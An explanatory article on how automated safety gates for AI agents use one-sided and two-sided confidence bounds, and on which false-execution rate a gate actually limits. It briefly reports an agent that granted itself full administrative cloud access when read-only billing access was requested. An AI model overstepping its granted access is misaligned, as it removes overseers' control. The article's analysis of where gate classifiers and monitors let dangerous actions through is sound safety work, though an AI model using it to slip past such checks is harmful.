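# One-sided and two-sided confidence bounds for limiting false executions by automated safety gates

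## What a safety gate decides and what a confidence bound says

A safety gate is an automated check that permits or refuses an action before it runs. Engineers use these gates on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. Each command is known as a tool call, and it might run a shell command, change a database or send a file. Most tool calls are harmless, but a few do irreversible damage, and a gate should stop those without holding up the rest.

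Some gates use measurements to estimate what an action will do. The estimate has a margin of error, and the designer must decide how much of that margin the gate has to allow for before it approves the action. Two standard statistical tools for this are the one-sided confidence bound and the two-sided confidence interval. They give slightly different limits on the same data, so the choice between them slightly changes which actions the gate approves.

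### The gate and its evidence

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on runtime safety for agents, formally defines a gate as a computable function with three inputs: the history of effects the agent has caused, the action it proposes, and a set of scores between 0 and 1 from automated judges. The function allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes a different one. The definition also requires the function to return its answer before the action takes effect.

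Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a gate of roughly this sort. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which someone at Anthropic asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier, a separate model call that checks the agent's actions, caught the mismatch.

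The classifier infers whether a call is harmful from the user's messages and the agent's commands, and it is sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

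Every gate is in this position to some degree. The consequences of an action arrive after the action, and even then nobody sees what would have happened had the agent held back. So a gate acts on an estimate, and it can refuse an action that would have helped or permit one that is in fact harmful. Permitting a harmful action is a false execution, and that is the error a confidence bound can limit. (Anthropic's classifier answers yes or no. A confidence bound needs a gate that works with a number.)

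### Effect, standard error and bound

The true effect of the action, θ (theta), is the average outcome if the agent acts minus the average outcome if it does not, on a scale where higher is better. The action is harmful when θ is below 0. θ is fixed but unknown, so the gate uses θ̂, an estimate of θ from data.

Permitting an action whenever θ̂ is at least 0 is a poor rule because it would permit a very slightly harmful action nearly half the time. When θ is just under 0, about half of the estimates fall above θ, and nearly all of those are at least 0.

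The standard error measures that scatter. It is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples of the same size. For the mean of n independent measurements, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n, so collecting four times as much data halves it.

A lower confidence bound (LCB) takes the estimate and moves it down by a multiple of the standard error. The multiple depends on the level α, the largest error probability that the designer will accept. For α = 0.05 it is 1.645, because a normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5 percent of the time. *Confidence Bounds for the Population Mean When σ is Known*, a chapter of an online statistics course, derives the upper bound and leaves the lower one to the reader as an exercise. It takes two lines. If the estimate is normally distributed around θ with standard error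 SE, then

P( (θ̂ − θ)/SE < 1.645 ) = 0.95

and multiplying through by SE and rearranging gives

P( θ̂ − 1.645 × SE < θ ) = 0.95.

The left side of the second inequality is the one-sided 95 percent lower bound. In general, a lower confidence bound at level α is a number calculated from data that exceeds the true value with probability at most α. An upper confidence bound, here θ̂ + 1.645 × SE, falls below the true value with probability at most α.

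A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit, and it misses the true value with probability at most α. The usual equal-tailed version allows an error probability of α/2 at each end. At α = 0.05, this is 2.5 percent per end, the multiple rises to 1.960, and the interval runs from θ̂ − 1.960 × SE to θ̂ + 1.960 × SE. Its lower limit is therefore lower than the 95 percent one-sided lower bound.

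The 95 percent is the method's coverage. Suppose a thousand teams each collect their own data on the same action and calculate a one-sided 95 percent lower bound. θ is the same for every team, but the data differ, and so do the bounds. About 950 of the bounds will lie below θ, as they should, and about 50 will lie above it. Each team has only one bound and cannot tell which group it is in. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that a finished interval either contains the true effect or does not. The 95 percent describes how often such intervals would contain the true effect over very many studies if every assumption behind the calculation were correct.

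In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that students, researchers, clinicians and statistics instructors often read a confidence interval as a probability statement about where the true value lies. The correct reading is less awkward for a gate than for a scientist, who usually wants to know about one particular study. Lytsy and colleagues recount that Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, thought of them as a guide to behaviour, in which the user adjusts what to do according to the limits without drawing a conclusion about the truth of the parameter. That description fits an automatic rule for permitting actions rather well.

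### Benefit from below, failure from above

If a gate estimates a benefit, it permits the action when the lower bound on the benefit is at least 0 (or some higher threshold). If it estimates a failure rate, it permits the action when the upper bound on that rate is below a tolerance ε, the highest rate that the operator accepts. These are the same rule with the sign flipped, since both make the estimate worse by a margin before comparing it with the threshold.

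Testing laboratories have long worked this way. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a technical note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers both lower and upper bounds for detectors, which should have a high probability of detection and a low rate of false alarms. A tester may conclude that the detection probability exceeds a required value if the lower bound is above that value, and that it falls short if the upper bound is below it. In one of Lu's examples, a detector succeeds in 17 of 20 trials. The estimate is 0.85, but the 90 percent lower bound, by the simplest method, is only about 0.75. If the required value were 0.80, the tester could not conclude that the detection probability exceeds it, even though the estimate does.

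For agents, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the failure-rate form to decide when an agent may perform a class of action unattended. The gate holds actions for human approval until there have been enough clean approvals in a row. The paper starts from a common rule of thumb, which is ten. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of N clean trials in a row would be (1 − ε)^N. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the 95 percent upper bound. For N = 10 the bound is 25.9 percent, so ten clean approvals cannot rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Getting the bound under a tolerance of 5 percent takes 59 clean approvals. The bound is the largest failure rate that the clean trials do not rule out at that confidence, and Taneja and Weber note that 25.9 percent is not the probability that the eleventh action fails.

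Some gates need both directions at once. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, study agents that write lessons from past tasks into their own memory, where a bad lesson can spoil later work. Their gate admits a lesson only if it passes three checks on test cases:

- The average gain on tasks that the lesson should help is high enough.
- The failure rate on cases built to trip it up is low enough.
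- The damage to tasks that the agent could already do is small enough.

Their theoretical analysis puts a one-sided lower bound on the gain and one-sided upper bounds on the failure rate and the damage. But the commitment rule, as they state it, compares the raw estimates with the thresholds and omits the margin from the analysis.

### CIVeX and the add_index case

*CIVeX* (Causal Intervention Verifier; Rovai, 2026) applies the lower-bound rule to individual tool calls. It is motivated by the concern that an agent's logs can be misleading. Suppose engineers mostly add indexes to database tables with heavy query traffic, and traffic also affects how fast the database responds. Comparing tables with and without an index then mixes the effect of the index with the effect of the traffic, a problem called confounding. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but does not remove the bias.

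CIVeX therefore starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects and a double-headed arrow wherever two variables share a hidden cause. It takes this graph as given and does not try to learn it from the data. It uses the graph to determine whether the action's effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data can reveal it. If so, CIVeX estimates the effect and calculates a one-sided lower bound on it. Then it returns one of four verdicts.

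| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| EXECUTE | The effect is identifiable, the lower bound is at or above the utility threshold, and the cost is within the risk limit |
| REJECT | The effect is identifiable, but the lower bound is below the threshold or the cost is over the limit |
| EXPERIMENT | The effect is not identifiable, but the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit |
| ABSTAIN | The effect is not identifiable, and the action is irreversible or too costly to try |

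Actions that change nothing, such as reading a value, run without this test, and malformed or forbidden actions get an immediate REJECT. After an EXPERIMENT verdict, the agent should gather the missing evidence, ideally by random assignment, and resubmit the action. If the operator is unsure which of several graphs is right, the effect must be identifiable under all of them, and CIVeX uses the lowest of the resulting bounds.

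Rovai works through one example. An agent proposes add_index, which adds an index to a database table, and the outcome is the delay saved, in milliseconds. In the graph, query volume and write volume each affect both whether a table has an index and how much delay it saves, and there is no hidden common cause. Adjusting for the two volumes therefore isolates the effect of the index. A linear regression gives an estimate of +3.10 with a one-sided 95 percent lower bound of +2.85. The bound is above the threshold of 0 and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is EXECUTE. CIVeX then issues a certificate that records the graph, the assumptions, the estimate, the bound and a fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can replay the decision. If the graph had included a double-headed arrow between index and outcome, which marks a hidden common cause, the verdict would have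 been EXPERIMENT or ABSTAIN, even with the same numbers.

Rovai does not report the standard error, but it follows from the other figures. The bound is 0.25 below the estimate, and 0.25/1.645 is about 0.15. The estimate is therefore about twenty standard errors above 0, which makes this a very easy case. A two-sided 95 percent interval would run from about 2.80 to 3.40, and a gate that used its lower limit would have made the same decision.

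If the regression had given +0.20 with the same standard error, the lower bound would have been about −0.05 and the verdict would have been REJECT, even though the best single guess would still be that the index helps a little. REJECT in CIVeX therefore covers both actions that look harmful and actions with too little data to tell.

### The factor of two

Rovai calls the choice of a one-sided bound "intentional and load-bearing", saying that such a bound at level α holds the probability of a false execution to α "without inflating the rate by a factor of two". The theoretical part of the paper, which Rovai cites for the details, proves the limit of α given a correct graph and a valid bound, but it contains no calculation for a two-sided interval. Readers have to work out which two-sided rule would have doubled the rate, and what the initial and doubled rates would be.

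*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an agent still works after a change, uses a two-sided interval for much the same purpose. The tester runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario, and the agent passes only if the lower end of the interval for its success rate reaches the required rate. The proof limits the probability of a wrong pass to α, the same limit that Rovai obtains with a one-sided bound.

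## Deciding which error rate to limit

Rovai and *AgentAssay* both limit the probability of a mistaken approval to α, but that probability depends on the denominator. An operator can measure false executions as a share of harmful proposals, all proposals, or the actions the gate permitted. The same gate can have a false execution rate of 5 percent by one of these measures and 86 percent by another.

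### Miss rate, joint rate and per-execution rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The gate permits 5 of the harmful actions and 720 of the 900 safe ones.

- The miss rate is P(execute | harmful), the share of harmful actions that the gate permits. Here it is 5/100, or 5 percent.
- The joint rate is P(execute and harmful), the share of all proposals that are both harmful and permitted. Here it is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent.
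- The per-execution rate is P(harmful | execute), the share of permitted actions that are harmful. Here it is 5/725, or about 0.7 percent.

The joint rate is the miss rate times π, the share of proposals that are harmful, so it never exceeds the miss rate. The per-execution rate can be far above both.

In statistical terms, the miss rate is a type I error rate and the per-execution rate is a false discovery rate. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, makes this distinction for gates that accept a classifier's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Such a gate in effect tests the hypothesis that the answer is wrong. A guarantee about accuracy among the accepted answers limits the false discovery rate rather than the type I error rate.

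### What a valid bound limits

The gate permits a harmful action only if the lower bound is at least 0. The bound is then above θ, which by definition happens with probability at most α. This limit holds for every harmful θ, so the miss rate, which is an average over harmful actions, is also at most α. The joint rate is at most πα.

For most harmful actions, the probability that the gate permits them is well below α. With a normally distributed estimate and α = 0.05, the gate permits an action with probability Φ(θ/SE − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 5 percent for an action that is only just harmful and 0.4 percent for one whose effect is one standard error below 0. By the same formula, the gate permits only 26 percent of safe actions whose effect is one standard error above 0, and about 80 percent of those whose effect is two and a half standard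 errors above.

All this requires the bound to have its stated coverage for each action separately. Some gates have a weaker guarantee because they predict the outcome of a new action from the outcomes of past ones, so their coverage is an average over actions as well as over data. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows that, with predictions of this kind, a test at level α limits only the joint rate to α. The miss rate can be as high as α/π, where π is the fraction of proposals that are harmful. At α = 0.05, that is 10 percent if half of the proposals are harmful and 50 percent if a tenth are. If only 5 percent are harmful, a gate that permits every action satisfies the guarantee.

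### How the mix of proposals sets the per-execution rate

Let a be the miss rate and b the share of safe actions that the gate permits. Out of all proposals, a share πa is harmful and permitted, and a share (1 − π)b is safe and permitted. Dividing the harmful part by the total gives

per-execution rate = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

The bound limits a. It does nothing about π, and b depends on how large the benefits are and how good the data is. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.8, the formula gives:

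| Share of proposals that are harmful (π) | Joint rate | Per-execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 5.0% | 86% |

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to scientific tests. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and tests at the 5 percent level detect 80 of them, the tests also pass 45 of the 900 drugs that don't work, so 36 percent of the 125 apparent successes are false.

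A low b also raises the per-execution rate. At π = 0.5, the rate rises from 6 to 20 percent when b falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A gate with noisy data refuses more often, and a larger share of what it permits is harmful, even though its bound is still valid.

Jin and Candès found the same effect in real data. They used a model to pick out molecules active against HIV from a collection in which only 3 percent were active. The model's prediction sets (the outcomes it could not rule out) contained the true outcome 90 percent of the time, as intended. But among the molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80 percent were inactive. Even at 99 percent coverage, more than 35 percent were inactive. Most of the sets contained both outcomes and so could not be wrong, which kept the average coverage up.

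Nobody knows π. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called Colquhoun's assumption that only 10 percent of tested effects are real "wholly unrealistic", but admitted that they had no better idea of the true figure. Their objection is fair, but it applies equally to reading a 5 percent test as a 5 percent per-execution rate, which also assumes a particular π.

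For a coding agent, π is probably small, and the error then goes in the opposite direction, making the gate look safer than it is. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier that missed 17 percent of dangerous actions wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real calls, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). If one call in a thousand were dangerous, about one permitted call in 6,000 would be dangerous. That per-execution rate of about 0.02 percent would look excellent even though the gate lets through about a sixth of the dangerous actions.

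π is higher for a gate that sees only the doubtful cases left over by an earlier filter, or one that faces an agent under attack. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives a more general reason for pessimism in a lecture on drug approval: bad proposals are much easier to come up with than good ones, so if proposing pays, most proposals may be bad.

### Two versions of the guarantee in CIVeX

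Rovai's formal guarantee places an upper limit of α on P(EXECUTE and θ < 0), which Rovai describes as the joint probability, "not the conditional false-discovery rate". Other parts of the paper contradict this. In the abstract, Rovai applies the limit to the "per-execute false-execution probability", and in Appendix K, Rovai states that the same proposition bounds the per-execute rate. Rovai defines that rate there as false executions divided by EXECUTE verdicts, not by all decisions.

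The proof supports only the joint version. It shows that a false execution requires the bound to exceed θ, which happens with probability at most α. It doesn't use the number of safe actions that the gate permits, and a per-execution rate can't be calculated without that number. If every proposal were harmful, every execution would be false, however small α was. The joint version is weaker than it needs to be, because Rovai assumes that the bound is valid for the effect of the action in question, and under that assumption the miss rate is also at most α.

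Rovai's results show how much the error rates can differ. The IHDP test set combines real records from a US infant-health trial with simulated outcomes, and 487 of its 7,470 cases are harmful. The Open Bandit test set consists of recommendation logs from a shopping site, where an item counts as safe if its true click rate is above average. Causal-ToolBench is Rovai's own simulated benchmark, and about half of its actions are harmful. The miss rates below and the per-execution rate in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

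| Rule | Test data | Miss rate | Joint rate | Per-execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | IHDP | 2.1% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Permit everything | IHDP | 100% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| ContextOnlyNoCausal | IHDP | 100% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| Naive click-rate rule | Open Bandit | 30% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet as verifier | Causal-ToolBench, moderate confounding | 4.6% | 2.3% | 7.5% |

ContextOnlyNoCausal, which uses the background variables without causal reasoning, permits all 487 harmful cases. A rule that permits everything does the same, so the two have the same joint rate. ContextOnlyNoCausal's per-execution rate is twice as high because it also refuses more than half of the beneficial cases. Claude Sonnet, when prompted to require a non-negative lower bound, would meet a 5 percent limit on the miss rate or the joint rate but exceed the same limit on the per-execution rate.

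Rovai compares CIVeX's false execution rate of 0.13 percent on IHDP with the α of 5 percent. This is a weak test, because a gate that permitted everything would score only 6.5 percent. It is better to compare α with the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that CIVeX permitted, which was 2.1 percent (10 of 487) and still within the limit.

Rovai reports that both rates are zero for CIVeX on Open Bandit and takes this as confirmation that the benchmark result carries over to production logs. But the reported figures imply that CIVeX permitted nothing, which makes its per-execution rate zero divided by zero, and so undefined. CIVeX was correct on 27 of the 48 items, and the figures for the naive rule imply that exactly 27 items were harmful. Since CIVeX had no false executions, it must have refused all 27 harmful items. Those refusals account for all its correct decisions, so it permitted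 none of the safe items either.

### How to promise a per-execution rate

An operator who wants to promise that at most 5 percent of permitted actions are harmful can bound that share directly. This requires a sample of past proposals with known outcomes, similar to those the gate will screen. The operator runs the gate on the sample, discards the proposals it refuses, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the harmful share of the rest. The operator doesn't need to know π or b, because the sample already reflects both.

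The confidence bound matters here too. Brom tested a rule that picks the lowest confidence threshold at which the measured accuracy among accepted answers reaches the target. The rule missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. It stops where the measured accuracy only just reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. A procedure called Learn then Test met the target in all 190 evaluations. It starts from the strictest threshold, tests whether accuracy among the accepted answers exceeds the target, and moves to looser thresholds until the test fails.

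Limiting the error rate among accepted cases requires a lot of labelled data. Under a similar rule that Brom examined, it takes 58 accepted cases to guarantee 95 percent accuracy and 298 to guarantee 99 percent, even if the sample contains no errors. Refused cases do not count, so a gate that permits one proposal in ten needs about ten labelled proposals for each accepted case.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply the idea to tool calls, and they limit average harm instead of the share of errors. Each call in the sample gets a loss between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the call was valid and otherwise measures how bad the consequence was. The gate may run calls directly up to a risk score τ if

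average loss among those calls + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of sample calls that the gate would run directly, K is the number of candidate values of τ, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and ε is the tolerance. In their simulation, with 40,000 sample calls, the square-root margin alone was about 0.010. The rule could certify a tolerance of 0.014, at which the true average loss was only 0.0035, and nothing lower. They also warn that the limit covers the permitted calls as a whole. If some later step runs only a subset of them, the harmful ones may be concentrated there.

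The alternative is to control the false discovery rate directly, as Jin and Candès do for a batch of m candidates. They give each candidate a p-value, which is roughly the smallest α at which its one-sided lower bound would clear the threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest k for which k candidates have p-values of at most qk/m, and selects those k. The expected share of selections that are false is at most q. With 100 candidates and q = 0.05, selecting 40 requires p-values of 0.02 or less, while selecting only 2 requires 0.001 or less. Unlike a fixed α, the procedure requires stronger evidence when good candidates are scarce. *ACS* (2025) reports that researchers have used the method in a way close to a safety gate, releasing trustworthy language-model outputs directly and sending the rest to human experts.

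The false discovery rate is an average over many batches, so a particular batch can be worse. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives an upper bound on the actual share of false discoveries in the selected set. Benjamini–Hochberg also needs all the p-values at once, whereas a gate has to decide on each action as it arrives. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for that situation, which come up again under repeated use.

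### Which rate for which purpose

The miss rate is the natural choice for a gate that must stop dangerous actions however often they occur. It does not depend on the ratio of harmful to safe proposals, so it remains meaningful when the traffic changes or an attacker chooses the proposals. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measure the miss rate of gates that check agents' finished work. They deliberately break the work and count how much of it the gate accepts, so the gate's behaviour cannot affect the denominator.

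Multiplying the joint rate by the number of proposals gives the expected number of false executions, which an operator needs when deciding how much repair work to plan for.

The per-execution rate is useful to people who rely on the permitted actions. An auditor with a set of CIVeX certificates wants to know what share of them are wrong, and a 5 percent miss rate does not measure that share.

Harmless calls can easily dilute both the joint rate and the per-execution rate. In the case above with π = 0.9, 45 of 125 permitted actions are harmful. If the agent also makes 9,000 harmless read-only calls and the gate permits them all, the per-execution rate falls from 36 percent to 0.5 percent, even though the same 45 harmful actions are permitted. An operator who reports either rate should leave out calls that skip the test, as read-only calls do in CIVeX. A gate can also meet a limit on any of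 the three rates by refusing everything, so none of them means much without b.

### Costs and the choice of α

A smaller α prevents some false executions and causes more refusals of safe actions. Let Cₑ be the cost of a false execution and Cᵣ the cost of refusing a safe action. If the miss rate equals α, the expected cost per proposal is

π α Cₑ + (1 − π)(1 − b) Cᵣ.

Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, uses the same expression for scientific tests. Since b rises with α, some value of α makes the total as small as possible. Suppose that half of the proposals are harmful, the harmful ones are only just harmful, and the safe ones have effects 2.49 standard errors above 0, so that α = 0.05 permits 80 percent of them. The best choices are then:

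| Cost of a false execution relative to a wrong refusal | Best α | Safe actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 27% |

In this example, the conventional 5 percent is best when a false execution is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That ratio rises to about 24 if only a tenth of the proposals are harmful, and to about 270 if one in a hundred is.

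An operator who cannot estimate π can plan for the worst case instead. An action that is only just harmful is approved with probability α, and one that is only just safe is refused with probability 1 − α. If the first mistake is K times as bad as the second, the expected losses are equal when α = 1/(K + 1). Tetenov gives the two familiar cases, K = 19 for a 5 percent level and K = 99 for 1 percent, but objects that this treats tiny and enormous errors alike. If the loss grows with the size of the effect, and the aim is to minimize the worst expected loss, a 5 percent level makes sense only if losses from wrong approvals weigh 102 times as much as losses from wrong refusals. The same 5 percent can therefore correspond to a ratio of 3, 19 or 102, so citing a loss ratio does little to justify it unless the model behind the ratio is also stated.

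Aisbett also finds that the best α is very sensitive to guesses about base rates and how harmful each kind of error is, and suggests using several levels, each tied to a different decision. A gate could run an action outright if the bound clears 0 at α = 0.001, run it in a sandbox if the bound clears 0 only at α = 0.05, and refuse it otherwise.

The harm from a false execution also varies greatly between actions. Anthropic grades harm in agent sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A single α will be too strict for the least harmful actions or too lax for the most harmful. CIVeX uses a single α with a separate cap on cost. Its scoring rule penalizes a false execution only about 1.5 times as much as a wrong refusal, which seems low for anything irreversible.

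Zhang and colleagues compared ways of allocating scrutiny in a simulation that assumes how well each safeguard works. When the gate ranked calls only by probability of failure, 14.75 percent of the agent's 20-step runs included a seriously harmful failure. When the gate also considered consequences, reversibility and the cost of each safeguard, the rate fell to 7.02 percent, and 8.7 percent of actions went to a human for approval. A simpler gate that ranked calls by probability times consequence lowered the rate to 5.82 percent but sent 12.6 percent of actions to a human.

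To compare two gates, Brom divides the extra reviews by the wrong actions they prevent. Adapted to the figures here, this measure gives roughly 65 extra approvals for each harmful run avoided, because the simpler gate needs about 0.8 more approvals per run and prevents a harmful run about once every 83 runs. By this measure, the simpler gate is better if avoiding a harmful run is worth more than 65 extra approvals.

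## Choosing a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval

Once the operator has chosen α, the gate needs a matching lower limit. At the same stated confidence, a gate using the usual two-sided interval would let through at most half as many harmful actions as one using a one-sided bound. Rovai's remark that a one-sided bound avoids inflating the false execution rate "by a factor of two" suggests instead that the two-sided interval would let through twice as many.

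### Proof of the one-sided guarantee

A false execution requires θ < 0 ≤ LCB, which puts the bound above the true effect. For a harmful action, therefore,

P(LCB ≥ 0) ≤ P(LCB > θ) ≤ α.

The same argument works for any threshold. If the operator requires a benefit of at least τ, the chance of permitting an action whose benefit is below τ is at most α.

The first inequality is usually quite loose, because a bound can be above θ and still be below 0. If θ is two standard errors below 0, the 95 percent bound is above θ in 5 percent of samples but reaches 0 in only about one in 7,500.

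The proof does not use an upper limit. A two-sided interval can miss θ by lying wholly above it or wholly below it. If the interval lies below a negative θ, its lower end is also negative, and the gate refuses. Only an interval wholly above θ can cause a false execution. In *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals*, Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) call the probability that the interval lies above θ the overestimation risk, and the probability that it lies below θ the underestimation risk. A gate runs only the overestimation risk, and they point out that the same is true of a drug company that claims its treatment works at least as well as the lower limit.

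### Where a factor of two can come from

An equal-tailed 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent of error at each end, so its lower end holds the miss rate to 2.5 percent.

| Lower limit used by the gate | Standard errors below the estimate | Error of the whole interval | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 95% bound | 1.645 | none (no upper end) | 5% |
| Lower end of an equal-tailed 90% interval | 1.645 | 10% | 5% |
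| One-sided 97.5% bound | 1.960 | none (no upper end) | 2.5% |
| Lower end of an equal-tailed 95% interval | 1.960 | 5% | 2.5% |

A valid 95 percent interval misses the true value at most 5 percent of the time, and overestimates are only some of those misses. So the risk of overestimation is at most 5 percent, however unevenly the interval splits its error between the two sides. This is why *AgentAssay* could prove a limit of α for a rule based on a two-sided interval. If the interval is equal-tailed, the limit is α/2.

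The lower end of a 90 percent interval is the same as the one-sided 95 percent bound. The interval can be wrong 10 percent of the time, but treating that figure as the false execution rate would overstate the rate by a factor of two. Rovai's sentence correctly warns against this mistake, because a one-sided bound at level α limits false executions to α, with no second error to add. But the sentence is wrong as a comparison between two gates with the same stated confidence, because the two-sided gate is safer.

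The error rate does double for a gate that can act in either direction. Suppose an agent may propose adding an index or dropping it, and the gate judges both proposals from one estimate of the index's value. It permits the addition if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above 0, and the removal if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below 0. If the index makes no difference, the gate permits each change 5 percent of the time, so it permits a pointless change 10 percent of the time. A pointless change does net harm if it has any cost. CIVeX would have this problem, because it compares an action's cost with a cap instead of subtracting the cost from the benefit.

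But here the one-sided rule permits a pointless change 10 percent of the time. Requiring 1.960 standard errors in each direction, as an equal-tailed 95 percent interval does, brings the total back to 5 percent. Subtracting the cost of a change from its estimated benefit also lowers the rate. If that cost is half a standard error, the gate permits a pointless change about 3.2 percent of the time, even with the 1.645 multiple.

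Statisticians have had the same argument about scientific tests. Gillibert and colleagues recount that Lombardi and Hurlbert objected to running a second one-sided test in the opposite direction because it doubles the error rate, and that Freedman denied that the actual risk doubles. The disagreement depends on whether the true effect, θ, can be exactly zero. If θ is even slightly negative, the only possible error is to call it positive, which has probability at most α. Gillibert and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately crude rule, which takes one measurement from each of two groups and declares that the group with the higher measurement has the higher average. This rule is always wrong if the two averages are identical, but wrong at most half the time if they differ at all.

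Freedman's position seems right for most scientific questions, where an effect of exactly zero is hard to believe. It is less safe for a gate, because both changes are harmful whenever the effect of an index is smaller than the harm done by making the change. That must be true of many database indexes.

### What the stricter rule costs

The two rules differ only in marginal cases, such as an index with an estimated saving of 0.27 milliseconds and a standard error of 0.15 (the standard error in Rovai's example).

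- The one-sided 95 percent bound is 0.27 − 1.645 × 0.15 = +0.02, so the gate executes the action.
- The lower end of the two-sided 95 percent interval is 0.27 − 1.960 × 0.15 = −0.02, so the gate refuses it.

With this standard error, the rules disagree only when the estimate is between about 0.247 and 0.294. Liang, Preacher and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from behavioural medicine in *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test*. An estimate of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.09 passes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level but fails a two-sided one.

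Rovai also ran CIVeX's estimator on data from a US job-training trial. The estimated gain was $1,676 per person and the one-sided lower bound was $626, which implies a standard error of about $638. The lower end of a two-sided interval would be about $425. Both are above zero, so both rules permit the action. Only the one-sided rule would permit it if the operator required a gain of, say, $500 to cover the cost of the training.

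How often the difference matters depends on the size of the true effect. With normally distributed estimates, the chance that each rule permits an action is:

| True effect, in standard errors | One-sided 95% bound | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Just below 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 2.49 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% |

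For safe actions, these percentages are what statisticians call power. The stricter rule lowers power from 80 to 70 percent in the fifth row, and the gap is never more than about 12.5 percentage points. Liang and colleagues give a formula for converting one figure into the other. At the 5 percent level it comes to

one-sided power ≈ Φ( Φ⁻¹(two-sided power) + 0.315 ),

where 0.315 is the difference between 1.960 and 1.645. A two-sided power of 80 percent, for example, becomes a one-sided power of about 88 percent. The formula is approximate for an ordinary two-sided test, because it leaves out the small chance that a beneficial effect looks significantly harmful. A gate refuses the action in that case, so for a gate with normally distributed estimates the formula is exact.

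The stricter rule also lowers the per-execution rate, but by less than half, because it permits fewer safe actions as well as fewer harmful ones. In the earlier example, where half of all proposals are harmful, the rate falls from about 6 percent to 3.4 percent if the safe actions have effects of 2.49 standard errors.

An operator can recover the lost power by collecting more data. To permit an action 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be z + 0.842 standard errors above 0, where z is the multiple that the gate uses. With a standard error of σ/√n, the number of measurements needed is

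n = (z + 0.842)² σ² / θ².

If the true effect is a tenth of σ, this comes to 619 measurements with the one-sided bound and 785 with the two-sided interval, or about 27 percent more. The percentage does not depend on θ or σ. It falls as the operator asks for more power or a smaller α:

| α | Power | Extra data for the two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 16% |
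| 0.001 | 80% | 10% |

Collecting a quarter more data is a minor inconvenience for a gate that reads from large logs, but a serious obstacle where observations are hard to obtain. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* (Parmar, Sydes and Morris, 2016) discusses trials in rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a standard design. One of its examples is a bone-cancer trial that needed 147 events, such as relapses or deaths, for 80 percent power with a two-sided 5 percent test. A one-sided 5 percent test would have needed about 116. Even so, Parmar and colleagues would consider one-sided tests only after trying to recruit more widely, follow patients for longer and choose a more informative outcome.

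For a gate, choosing between the two rules amounts to choosing α, because the lower end of an equal-tailed 95 percent interval is the one-sided bound at α = 0.025. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost table, a level of 2.5 percent is best when a false execution is about 6 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a level of 5 percent is best when it is 2.7 times as bad. An operator who judges the ratio to be about 6 can use a one-sided 97.5 percent bound and report it as such, which describes the gate more clearly than reporting the equivalent two-sided 95 percent interval.

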